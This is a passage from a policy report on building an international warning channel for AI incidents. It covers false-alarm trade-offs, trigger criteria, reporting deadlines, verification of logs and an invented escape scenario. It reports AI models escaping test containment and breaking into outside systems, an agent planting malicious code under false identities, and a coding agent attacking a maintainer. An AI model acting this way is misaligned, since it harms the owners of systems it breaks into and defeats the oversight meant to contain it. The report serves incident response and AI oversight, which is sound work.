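Each power would probably warn its partners. American agencies already issue joint warnings with the other Five Eyes countries, and China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026, which some in Washington regard as a rival to the American-led Pax Silica. Countries close to neither power would probably be warned last. A wider channel hosted by a multilateral body could reach them, but the White House has objected to global governance of AI and, according to Stan, the United States has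 asked the G20 not to govern the technology.

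## When to raise the alarm, and what false alarms cost

Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced a trigger for its AI line. Any trigger will sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes miss real dangers or catch them too late. A better test can reduce both kinds of mistake, but with a given test, a more sensitive trigger catches more dangers, and catches them sooner, only by raising more false alarms.

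### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers and governments see 10,000 worrying signs from AI systems, and that 1 in 100 comes from a real danger. A test that catches 90% of the real dangers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless signs would raise 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be true. The test would be right about nearly 95% of all signs, but most of its alarms would be false because harmless signs outnumber real dangers 99 to 1.

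| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The test catches 99% of real dangers | 17% |
| The test wrongly flags only 1% of harmless signs | 48% |
| 1 sign in 10 is a real danger | 67% |
| 1 sign in 1,000 is a real danger | 2% |

Catching more of the real dangers barely changes the result. Flagging fewer harmless signs, or testing only signs that already look suspicious, helps much more.

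*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar calculation for the four questions that states use to decide whether to notify the WHO. One investigator applied the questions to 175 past disease events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, which events had mattered internationally. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events that mattered and 80 of the 129 that did not, so about 35% of the alarms were true. The investigator's answers on whether an event was serious agreed with the experts' only half the time, while those on travel and trade restrictions agreed 96% of the time. Relying on the word "serious" in an AI channel may well lead to similar disagreement.

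Edelstein and colleagues find this error rate acceptable because a missed epidemic is far worse than an unnecessary report, and because states send few reports. They warn that it could become a problem if states sent more. The error rate would also look worse if real dangers were rarer. About a quarter of the events in their study mattered. If only 1 in 100 had, fewer than 2% of the alarms raised by the same questions would have been true.

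Better information can prevent some false alarms. On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake early warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*). Security staff could similarly mistake an authorised AI hacking test for an attack unless the testers told them beforehand.

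### When an alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is probably false can still justify action. Suppose a precaution costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and averts a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. Doing nothing loses *p* × *L* on average, so acting has the lower average cost whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

Suppose the loss is 100 and an alarm has a 15% chance of being true, as in the example. A precaution that costs 2, such as having a water utility's engineers check their logs, is worth taking if the chance is above 2%, so the utility should take it. A precaution that costs 30, such as taking the control system offline, is worth taking only if the chance is above 30%, so the utility should not take it. Checking the logs is the right decision even though the engineers will find nothing about 85% of the time.

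A second test changes the answer for the expensive precaution. The table assumes that this test is independent of the first, has the same error rates, and checks every alarm the first one raises.

| Result for 10,000 signs | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught, out of 100 | 90 | 81 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 25 |
| Chance that an alarm is true | 15% | 77% |
| Net saving from the precaution costing 2 | 7,830 | about 7,890 |
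| Net saving from the precaution costing 30 | –8,550 | about 4,930 |

The second check makes almost no difference for the cheap precaution, so waiting for it would waste lead time, but it turns a large loss into a large gain for the expensive one.

The rule also explains why we cannot judge the harm of a false alarm from the alarm alone. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* points out that a precaution is useful only if it costs less than the damage it prevents, so everyone who benefits from earthquake alerts must tolerate some false ones. Even users with little tolerance for false alerts should usually set the threshold well below the level of shaking that does damage, because a threshold at that level mostly produces missed alerts.

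The person who pays for a precaution may not be the one who suffers the loss. Suppose an escaped model would do 100 units of damage, but only 10 would fall on the developer. For a precaution costing 2 units, the developer's threshold is 2/10, or 20%, so it would ignore an alarm with a 15% chance of being true, even though society's threshold is 2/100, or 2%. Donors who ignored the Somalia forecasts were in a similar position, since they would have paid for early aid, while other people died without it. This is a good reason not to let developers set their own triggers.

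### Levels with matching responses

The arithmetic so far assumes that the precaution averts the whole loss, but few precautions do. The threshold rises in inverse proportion to the share of the loss averted. If the loss is 100, a precaution that costs 10 and averts all of it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 10%. If the precaution averts only half the loss, the chance must be above 20%, so an alarm with a 15% chance of being true no longer justifies it.

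Partial protection also makes several alert levels useful. Suppose that checking the logs costs 2 and averts 40 of the 100, while going offline costs 30 and averts everything. Checking the logs is worth doing above a 5% chance. After that, going offline averts only the remaining 60, so it is worth doing above a 50% chance. The utility should therefore check its logs after the first alarm, when the chance is 15%, and go offline only after the second check, when it is 77%. With one alert level, it would either go offline far too often or do nothing until the second check.

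Each level should therefore call for a different action. A level that changes nobody's behaviour only adds confusion, as the flu phases did in 2009. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* (2026) applies the same reasoning to climate and health. Updating a clinical alert takes few resources and is useful even if the forecast is wrong, so many false alarms are acceptable. Moving large numbers of staff requires more confidence because other patients lose their services.

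Alert levels should probably carry a stated probability as well as a name. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared ordinary warning maps with maps giving the chance of a tornado. People who saw the probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more, but colour-coding led to several misunderstandings. A stated probability also makes it harder to call a reasonable alert a mistake if nothing happens, since a 15% chance means the event probably won't occur.

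Institutions may face more lasting blame for missing a disaster than for warning of one that never comes. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) contrasts the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière with the failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand. Later reviewers judged the evacuation justified although no major eruption followed, while the failures to warn brought lasting criticism. These are a few prominent cases, and an alleged false alarm can also harm an institution, as the attacks on the WHO over swine flu show.

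### Whether people stop listening

The cost-loss rule treats each alarm separately, so it leaves out any harm false alarms do by making people ignore later warnings. Tornado researchers have studied whether this happens most closely, because about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). After they controlled for other factors, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%, about as large an effect as that of warning time. But they did not observe whether people took shelter, so something else about areas with many false alarms could explain part of the effect.

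For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people in counties affected by 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010, usually within a month of the event, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to act. A ratio ten points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking action.

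Yet almost 65% of respondents rated false alarms as very rare, although more than half of the warnings in most of the counties were false. How common respondents thought false alarms were did not predict what they did. It is therefore unclear how false alarms could have changed their behaviour. Only 11% of the households sampled took part, and older people were heavily overrepresented.

*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect. It used four online surveys of about 4,160 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016, and matched their answers to each county's warning record. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had taken protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. However, participants were recalling past tornadoes without the telephone survey's one-month limit. The average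 county had also had only about 13 warnings in five years, so its ratio was noisy, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

Missed alarms reduce trust too. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a large regional survey in which people who thought the warning system gave false alarms or missed events trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were also less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. A forecaster therefore cannot protect trust simply by staying silent.

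The Weather Service began putting more weight on avoiding false alarms after the deadly tornadoes of 2011. Between 2011 and 2015 the false-alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes that forecasters detected fell from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. For every 100 tornadoes, that is roughly 68 fewer false alarms and 17 more tornadoes without a warning. The trade was worthwhile only if a missed tornado does less harm than four false alarms, which is possible if most of the missed tornadoes were weak.

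People may also tire of accurate alarms. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2023), tracked the movements of 17 million mobile devices around more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People moved quickly after alerts in the first months of the war but responded much less by the summer of 2022. The response faded even where the alerts were more reliable, and it was weakest where people had recently spent a long time under alert. The researchers estimate that the public's response prevented 35–45% of potential civilian casualties, and that 8–15% of the casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

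Some people who ignore a warning have no good way to act on it. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency*, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 survivors of two deadly tornadoes in Georgia. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. The sample is small and excludes people who died, but the finding fits the software maintainers who lacked the staff to act on Anthropic's reports in 2026.

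These studies suggest that false alarms probably reduce the response somewhat, though nobody has established by how much. The evidence does not justify keeping quiet about a severe danger for fear of raising a false alarm. It also comes from the general public, whereas an AI channel would mostly alert officials and security staff. The most similar group studied here is nurses. Devices in adult intensive care raise about 820 alarms per patient each day, and more than 80% need no action, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026). In one survey cited by *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026), 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led staff to silence or ignore alarms. For professionals, the number of alarms seems to matter at least as much as the share that are false.

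### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt to write triggers for AI. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI laws and from rules for health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight. An assessor works through these in order.

| Criterion | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system help cause the event? | If not, discard it |
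| 2. Scope | Do existing laws exclude it, as some exclude military uses? | If so, discard it |
| 3. Immediate trigger | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's files, or did the developer lose control? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | If so, assess them as a group |
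| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Severe harm counts towards escalation |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? | Severe harm that spreads is escalated |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? | Counts separately from severity |
| 8. Near miss | Did it reveal a weakness that threatens other systems or countries? | If so, send an alert |

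"Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, while an alert means only that they should share information or offer help. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, asking at which step each would have set off a response and what evidence was available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed.

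| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-made news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network of websites planted false stories in AI training data | Escalate |
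| An exposed database on the AI-agent platform Moltbook revealed 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

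The criteria worked best on the spying case, a distinct and severe event that met the immediate trigger. The school shooting is a harder case. The researchers discard it because AI did not cause the attack, but the alleged failure was that a company had a warning and did not pass it on. Local police needed that warning more than foreign governments did, so it is defensible for an international channel to discard the case, but a national channel should not copy the rule.

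The assessors' judgement also seems to have decided whether two of the cases passed the severity test. Gomez and colleagues report that the image and psychological-harm cases passed once they had grouped the incidents, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add these up, so other assessors could have decided differently.

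### Four ways to miss an incident

According to Gomez and colleagues, four faults in current rules cause officials to miss incidents. One is waiting for confirmed harm, which the developer may never see. Criterion 3 avoids this for three kinds of AI event, much as the health rules do for diseases such as smallpox. The study covers rules as they stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. However, "loss of developer control" would probably have applied once OpenAI found that models had taken over an internal system, six days before the break-in.

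A trigger that doesn't require proof of harm has to be narrow, because requiring proof protects against false alarms. It suits events that are rare, easy to recognise and so dangerous that the potential harm far outweighs the inconvenience of a phone call. The theft of a model file would qualify, but an odd remark in a model's written reasoning would not.

Assessing every incident separately is another fault. At its peak Grok produced about 6,700 of the sexualised images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, but millions together could score 4 or 5. European financial rules already require banks to add together computer failures with the same root cause. Under criterion 4, an assessor would group AI incidents that share a technical flaw, a dangerous capability or a context of use, within a set period. To do this, someone must see reports from several developers. Gomez and Machado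 acknowledge in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that even this would not catch everything. Intelligence agencies and journalists found some influence campaigns that had left no sign in any developer's systems.

Some thresholds are hard to apply under pressure. Engineers cannot quickly decide whether an event infringes fundamental rights under European law. California's thresholds for casualties and damage are clear, but they exclude a breach that moderately harms 10,000 users. The European financial rules fall between these, using criteria that staff can check, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or effects in at least two EU countries.

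The remaining fault is treating every harm as an event with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trigger based on the presence of harm would fire every week, while one based on a new event would never fire. Gomez and colleagues propose following the example of banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Developers would have to agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set limits for unusual changes.

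### Watching a rate

The same method could apply to escapes from test environments. Anthropic's review found about one break-in for every 47,000 test runs. Suppose a regulator counts break-ins over the next 47,000 runs and wants to know if a new model escapes four times as often. If break-ins occur independently, the choice of trigger gives these results:

| Alert when break-ins reach | Chance of a false alarm if the rate has not changed | Chance of catching a fourfold rise |
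|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 91% |
| 3 | 8% | 76% |
| 4 | 2% | 57% |

The best row depends on what the alert leads to. Two break-ins are enough if it only prompts a telephone call to the developer, but four would be more sensible if it stops all testing. The starting rate is also uncertain because it is based on three events, and Gomez and colleagues expect that reliable baselines will require data from several developers over a long period. Until those data exist, a rate trigger should supplement the immediate triggers, since a single break-in may be serious enough to report.

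### When minor reports bury a serious one

A broader reporting rule brings in more of the serious cases, but it can lead to fewer being found if staff can't examine every report. Suppose an international office can examine 2,000 reports a year. A broad rule brings in 10,000, of which ten are serious. If staff can't tell at first sight which ones are serious and pick at random, they will find two of the ten on average. If a narrower rule brings in 500 reports, including eight of the serious ones, staff can examine them all and find all eight.

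Grouping and rate monitoring need large numbers of minor reports, which seems to conflict with this. The conflict is smaller if the minor reports arrive as data rather than as messages. Developers could regularly submit counts in a common format, and software could search them for clusters and unusual rises. The few events on the immediate list would go straight to a person on duty. Canada's news-scanning system sorted reports of outbreaks in a similar way.

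Legal penalties can undo this arrangement. A company that is punished for leaving something out, but not for sending too much, will mark everything urgent and leave the sorting to the receiver. Requiring the sender to choose an alert level and estimate the probability of harm would discourage this, especially if the office compared each company's past estimates with what happened. A company that marked 200 reports urgent, none of which proved serious, would then have to explain its judgement.

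## What an international AI channel would need at each step

The table covers nine cases in which somebody had a warning to pass on and shows which step caused the longest delay in each. The table leaves out the line between Washington and Beijing because neither government is known to have used it.

| Case | Slowest step | Time lost there |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, 2011 | Acting | 4 months, from the warning of possible local famine to the declaration |
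| Zamzam camp, 2024 | Verifying | 6 months, from MSF's survey to the finding of famine |
| SARS, 2002–03 | Reporting | 11 weeks, from the first news-scanning alert to China's report |
| Swine flu, 2009 | Acting | 5 months, from ordering vaccine to receiving it |
| Ebola, 2014 | Judging | 20 weeks, from the WHO's announcement to its alarm |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Acting | Up to 6 weeks, from the alarm to many governments' main restrictions |
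| Chernobyl, 1986 | Reporting | 68 hours, from the explosion to the first Soviet statement |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Judging | 46 days, from the first sign to the break-in |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Acting | More than 6 weeks, by which time about 2% of the expected flaws had a fix |

Acting was the slowest step in four cases. Detection was the slowest in none, partly because people study warnings that somebody had and failed to pass on, and a danger that nobody noticed leaves little to study. A channel for AI would still depend on developers watching their own tests for signs of danger.

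### Reporting

The Soviet government knew about Chernobyl in 1986, as the Chinese government knew about SARS in 2003, and each feared the consequences of sharing what it knew. With AI, a company usually has the information first. The information has to pass from the company to its own government and then to other countries, and it can be held back at either step. Since June 2026, an executive order has let American developers voluntarily give their government up to 30 days' access to a model before release (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). If a company does this, the US government could learn of a dangerous capability weeks before any other government, but the order does not require it to tell them.

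The company could send the same short notice to its own government and to an international desk, a small office staffed at all hours. The first notice would give the time of the incident, the model involved, the outside systems it reached and whether the company has stopped it. The cause can come later. A government worried about secrets could have 12 hours to remove them, after which the desk would pass on what it had. If the company knows whose systems its model entered, it should phone the owner before doing anything else.

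The reporting deadline, perhaps 24 hours, has to run from a recorded event, such as a staff member opening a monitoring alert. The deadline in the International Health Regulations runs from when officials finish their assessment, which gives them a reason to assess slowly.

Governments have begun to promise something like this. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including Britain, France, Japan, Canada, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Hugging Face, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) in Paris. It recognises the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The last phrase matters most because it would cover what OpenAI's staff saw in May. But the declaration sets no deadline, and its signatories promise only to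 explore whether a shared mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the text lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). That seems right about the duty to report, although officials can build on even a vague promise.

Senders also need some protection. Peru, India and South Africa lost money by reporting outbreaks, and American companies that admitted escapes in 2026 were subpoenaed. Member governments could agree that a notice alone is never grounds for a fine, a ban or a new export restriction. This should protect the report but not the conduct it describes, since otherwise a company could excuse a reckless test by reporting it. Governments should also penalize silence. Protection and penalties each reduce how likely discovery must be before reporting becomes the better choice, as in the example of the hidden outbreak.

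Some warnings will have to come from other people. The Paris signatories promised secure channels for employees and others who raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues) went further and suggested copying the generous payments the US government offers to employees who report illegal or harmful acts. An international desk could hardly afford such payments, but it could accept a report from someone who fears their own government would protect the company.

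Victims need a way to ask who attacked them. Hugging Face found out only through a partly lucky exchange with OpenAI. A desk could have sent the times and methods of the attack to every frontier developer and asked each one whether any of its models had been active then. A company might lie, but a signed denial would be a serious liability if it were shown to be false.

Government testers are another source, and their duties are often vague. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that the government had not settled what should happen when the institute's researchers find a serious risk. If the institute's mandate required it to tell the desk about such risks, that would settle part of the question.

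### Verifying

The checks in Zamzam, in Guangdong and at Mayak were slow because the people who controlled each site kept outsiders out. After an AI incident, investigators would need access to a company's servers. The company could share a log file with them in minutes, without anyone needing a visa or a safe road. But the same file may hold trade secrets, stolen passwords or instructions for an attack, so the company would have better reasons to refuse than most people who control a site.

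CAISI, the American testing centre, has the easiest access. It made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report. These agreements are not enough on their own for an international channel. American tests of models' hacking skill are voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), and a foreign government has little reason to trust a tester who works for the government sending the warning. A better arrangement would pair the home country's testers with a team from a third country that both sides have accepted in advance. Both teams would read the same records on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions.

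A receiving government can check some claims without seeing any secrets.

| What the sender claims | What outsiders can check | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Our model broke into your system | Times, network addresses and passwords, against the victim's own logs | The model and the test |
| We have stopped it | Whether the intruder's activity has ended | The company's internal network |
| We have not altered our logs | The file's cryptographic hash, against one the company lodged earlier | The logs, until an inspector reads them |
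| The model can do this dangerous thing | The model's answers to the testers' own tasks, through remote access | The model's files and training method |
| It was an accident | Very little | Nearly everything that would prove it |

The check in the third row works only if developers start it before an incident. If a developer sent the desk a hash of its test logs every night, much as Anthropic published hashes of unfixed flaws, an inspector could tell months later whether anyone had changed the logs. The hashes would not show that the logs were complete originally, so a developer could still leave out an embarrassing test. No such technique exists for the last row, so only the visiting testers could judge that claim, using the company's own records.

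Alerts also need to be checked quickly. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from two national institutes. The French institute recommends asking which decision the results will inform, then running light tests to see whether anything is worth pursuing. The Canadian institute wants testers to be open about their aims and methods but withhold details that would help an attacker. An alert check could follow both, with a day for the light tests and longer for the rest. Precautions that take little effort should go ahead in the meantime.

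### Judging

An AI panel could expect the kind of pressure that Sudan's government put on the IPC and USAID put on FEWS NET. It would also have few potential members without ties to the companies involved.

The desk could call on any five members of a standing panel of perhaps 20 people within hours. Members' names and interests would be published from the start, unlike those of the WHO's flu committee. Nobody who has worked recently for the reporting company should sit on its case, and the reporting state would give evidence but have no vote. In January 2020 the WHO's committee on the new coronavirus split evenly over whether to declare an emergency, and the declaration came a week later. The desk's director should therefore be able to issue an alert when the panel cannot agree, and should have to publish the reasons afterwards.

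Funding is the easier part of making the channel independent because the sums are small. Keeping one post staffed for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. Three such posts (a duty officer, a technical analyst and a liaison officer) would need about 15 people. The IPC ran on 60 paid staff and $8.5 million in 2024, so a desk of this size should cost a few million dollars a year, even with higher pay for analysts. If no government supplied more than a fifth of the budget and all paid three years ahead, the desk could stay open after losing any one government's funding.

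The panel should assess danger and leave the response to governments. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members presented their preliminary report in July 2026, took the same approach. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations, saying that these would politicise its evidence.

*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), by a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, proposes a US AI risks council that an international panel could partly copy. Laboratories and intelligence officials would meet every week to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. They would look for the most dangerous plausible explanation for the signals, and one senior White House official would be accountable for what happened next. Participants in such meetings might have connected OpenAI's warning signs from May, June and July if the company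 had shared them. The classified part of the proposal would not work internationally, because American intelligence officials will not share sources with Chinese ones. An international panel would have to work from what governments chose to release, and would look mainly for patterns across companies and countries.

### Alerting

The health rules put a confidential notification before a public alarm, and this order suits AI even better because a public alert can help attackers. The desk would send a confidential notice to every member's contact office within an hour of the panel's judgement. The notice would describe the danger and the defensive steps but leave out any working method of attack. Only governments whose systems are exposed would get technical details, since details sent to a hundred offices would probably leak.

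The desk would go public once a fix was available, attacks had begun, or the panel judged that the danger had reached an agreed level. It would also have to go public within 30 days unless the panel extended the limit by a recorded vote, which would stop two large powers from keeping an embarrassing incident secret indefinitely.

Each contact office should acknowledge a notice in writing within two hours. The acknowledgement would confirm only that the message had arrived, so a duty officer could send it without asking a minister. If the office did not reply, the desk would try a second number, then the embassy. After six hours without a reply, it would record the failure where other members could see it. Monthly test messages would reveal any dead telephone numbers before an emergency.

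### Acting

An alert has to reach someone with the authority to do something, and for AI that authority is scattered.

| Response | Who can order it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a fix | Whoever runs the system, sometimes under orders from a national regulator | Nobody may have written the fix |
| Restricting who can use a model | The developer or its home government | Copies of open-weight models stay in use |
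| Stopping a test or pausing a deployment | The developer, and regulators where the law allows | The developer may be unable to reach every copy |
| Lending experts | Any member government | The affected country has to let them in |

The desk could not order any of these responses, and governments would probably not join if it could. Each member would file a sheet on joining that names the official who can order each response and gives the time it takes. An annual exercise would test whether the sheet was accurate. The American sheet might name the Treasury for software flaws, since the June order directs it to set up a clearing house that coordinates scanning and repairs with industry, though on a voluntary basis.

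The developers who signed in Paris committed to having mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. If they keep this promise, the developer, as the first to see an escape, will already have the fastest way to respond. Open-weight models cannot be shut down this way, so the only useful responses are repairs and expert help. Members would have to agree on a fund to pay for these before an alert arrives, as donors do in anticipatory action.

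### Who could host the desk

None of the bodies below sends AI alerts across borders today.

The US-China line would join the two governments that matter most. George Chen of The Asia Group told Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, that it "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". But the channel that the two governments opened in Geneva in 2024 did not outlast the change of American administration, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Geneva delegations were also mismatched. The Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese side included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade.

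The institutes' network dates from 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and that Britain became its coordinator. It works on methods. It has finished a first guide to good testing, and its members have jointly tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Some pairs of members go further. Britain and Canada agreed in October to share information on frontier risks and capabilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

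Testers can also cause incidents. The former CISA head's article mentions an Anthropic agent that tried to plant malicious code in open-source software under false identities. According to the British institute's October account, this happened during a test the institute was running. A desk attached to the network would therefore need staff who do no testing and who can receive reports against the network's members.

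The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has a reporting framework and a public incident monitor. In the monitor's entry on the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, software wrote the summary, linked it to press articles and classed the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure, a label that lawyers would dispute. Because the monitor starts from press articles, it cannot warn anyone before journalists do. The framework is more useful because it could supply the desk's reporting form.

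All 193 UN member states attended the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The same week, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held a summit that included a workshop on testing. The Dialogue lasted two days, and its present mandate covers one more session, in May 2027. The UN's scientific panel on AI reports once a year, with shorter papers in between. These bodies can give a warning channel legitimacy, but none of them works fast enough to handle an incident.

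The agreement establishing China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) makes it an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Eight more signed by the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO's main functions are technical standards, compatible systems and open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The only warning system Xi has announced with it is for weather. Veronika Blablová notes in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little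 is known about how WAICO will operate or who will fund it.

The industry candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, through which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information on threats and worrying capabilities.

| Possible host | Members | Speed | Trust | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China line | Two | Potentially minutes, but no sign that it is open | Low between the two, and others are shut out | Depends on who staffs it |
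| Institutes' network | Ten, without China | Meets occasionally | High among members | The highest of any public body here |
| OECD | Mostly rich countries, without China | Follows the press | Fairly high among members | Good on definitions, little on testing |
| UN bodies | Nearly every country | Yearly | The widest, though politics is slow | Strong panel, no testing staff |
| WAICO | At least 37 signatories, without the United States | Unknown | Low in Washington and much of Europe | Unknown, with Chinese expertise to draw on |
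| Frontier Model Forum | Companies only | Potentially hours | Low among governments and victims | Very high |

The network looks like the best starting point because its skill would take years to build elsewhere, and its membership can grow. The desk could borrow the OECD's form and accept any government willing to name a contact office, including WAICO's members. MacCarthy and Schonander want any wider forum to stay strictly non-regulatory, and a desk that only passes on notices would meet that condition.

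Washington may still object, but a desk that began with the Paris signatories and the EU could receive notices directly from three of the largest American developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris text although their government did not. Google and Meta did not sign, and China would remain outside. At first, the most realistic way to reach Beijing is for the United States to pass notices along the bilateral line, so the desk's reach would depend on the weakest connection in the system.

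### One alert, hour by hour

In this invented case, a company is testing a model's hacking skill when the model gets onto the internet and breaks into a supplier of cargo software in another country. Ports in 31 countries use the software. Nobody else knows that a criminal gang has found the same flaw and will start attacking ports at hour 96.

- **Hour 0.** A monitoring alert shows the model on an outside server. The engineer on duty stops the test.
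- **Hour 2.** The company sends its first notice to its government and the desk. It lists the addresses that the model reached, with the times, and gives the cause as unknown.
- **Hour 3.** The desk traces the addresses to the supplier and notifies the contact office in the supplier's country.
- **Hour 5.** The contact office acknowledges and telephones the supplier, whose staff find the log-ins at the listed times, cancel the stolen passwords and start on a fix.
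- **Hour 12.** Testers from the company's country and a third country finish reading the logs, which show how the model got in.
- **Hour 17.** Five panel members agree that others could probably find the flaw.
- **Hour 18.** The desk alerts all its members in confidence. It advises ports to close remote access to the software, which takes four hours and slows their work.
- **Hour 42.** The supplier releases the fix, and the desk goes public, because attackers can now work out the flaw from the repair.
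- **Hour 78.** The last ports finish installing the fix, 18 hours before the attacks.

If the company waits 72 hours to understand what happened before it reports, each later step is delayed by three days unless somebody else raises the alarm. In the third column, the supplier independently notices the intruder at hour 40 and reports it an hour later. In the last column, the company reports on time, but officials in the supplier's country suspect a trick and hold the notice for a day.

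| Hour at which | As designed | Company waits, nobody else reports | Company waits, supplier reports | Officials hold the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The desk gets its first report | 2 | 74 | 41 | 2 |
| The supplier learns of the break-in | 5 | 77 | 40 | 29 |
| The desk alerts its members | 18 | 90 | 57 | 18 |
| The fix is ready | 42 | 114 | 77 | 66 |
| Ports finish installing it | 78 | 150 | 113 | 102 |
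| Gap to the attacks at hour 96 | 18 hours early | 54 hours late | 17 hours late | 6 hours late |

The supplier's own report does not get the fix done in time, but it gives ports 39 hours to close remote access instead of six. That extra time is the reason to give victims their own reporting route. The route also weakens the company's motive for waiting, since the supplier may reveal the incident anyway.

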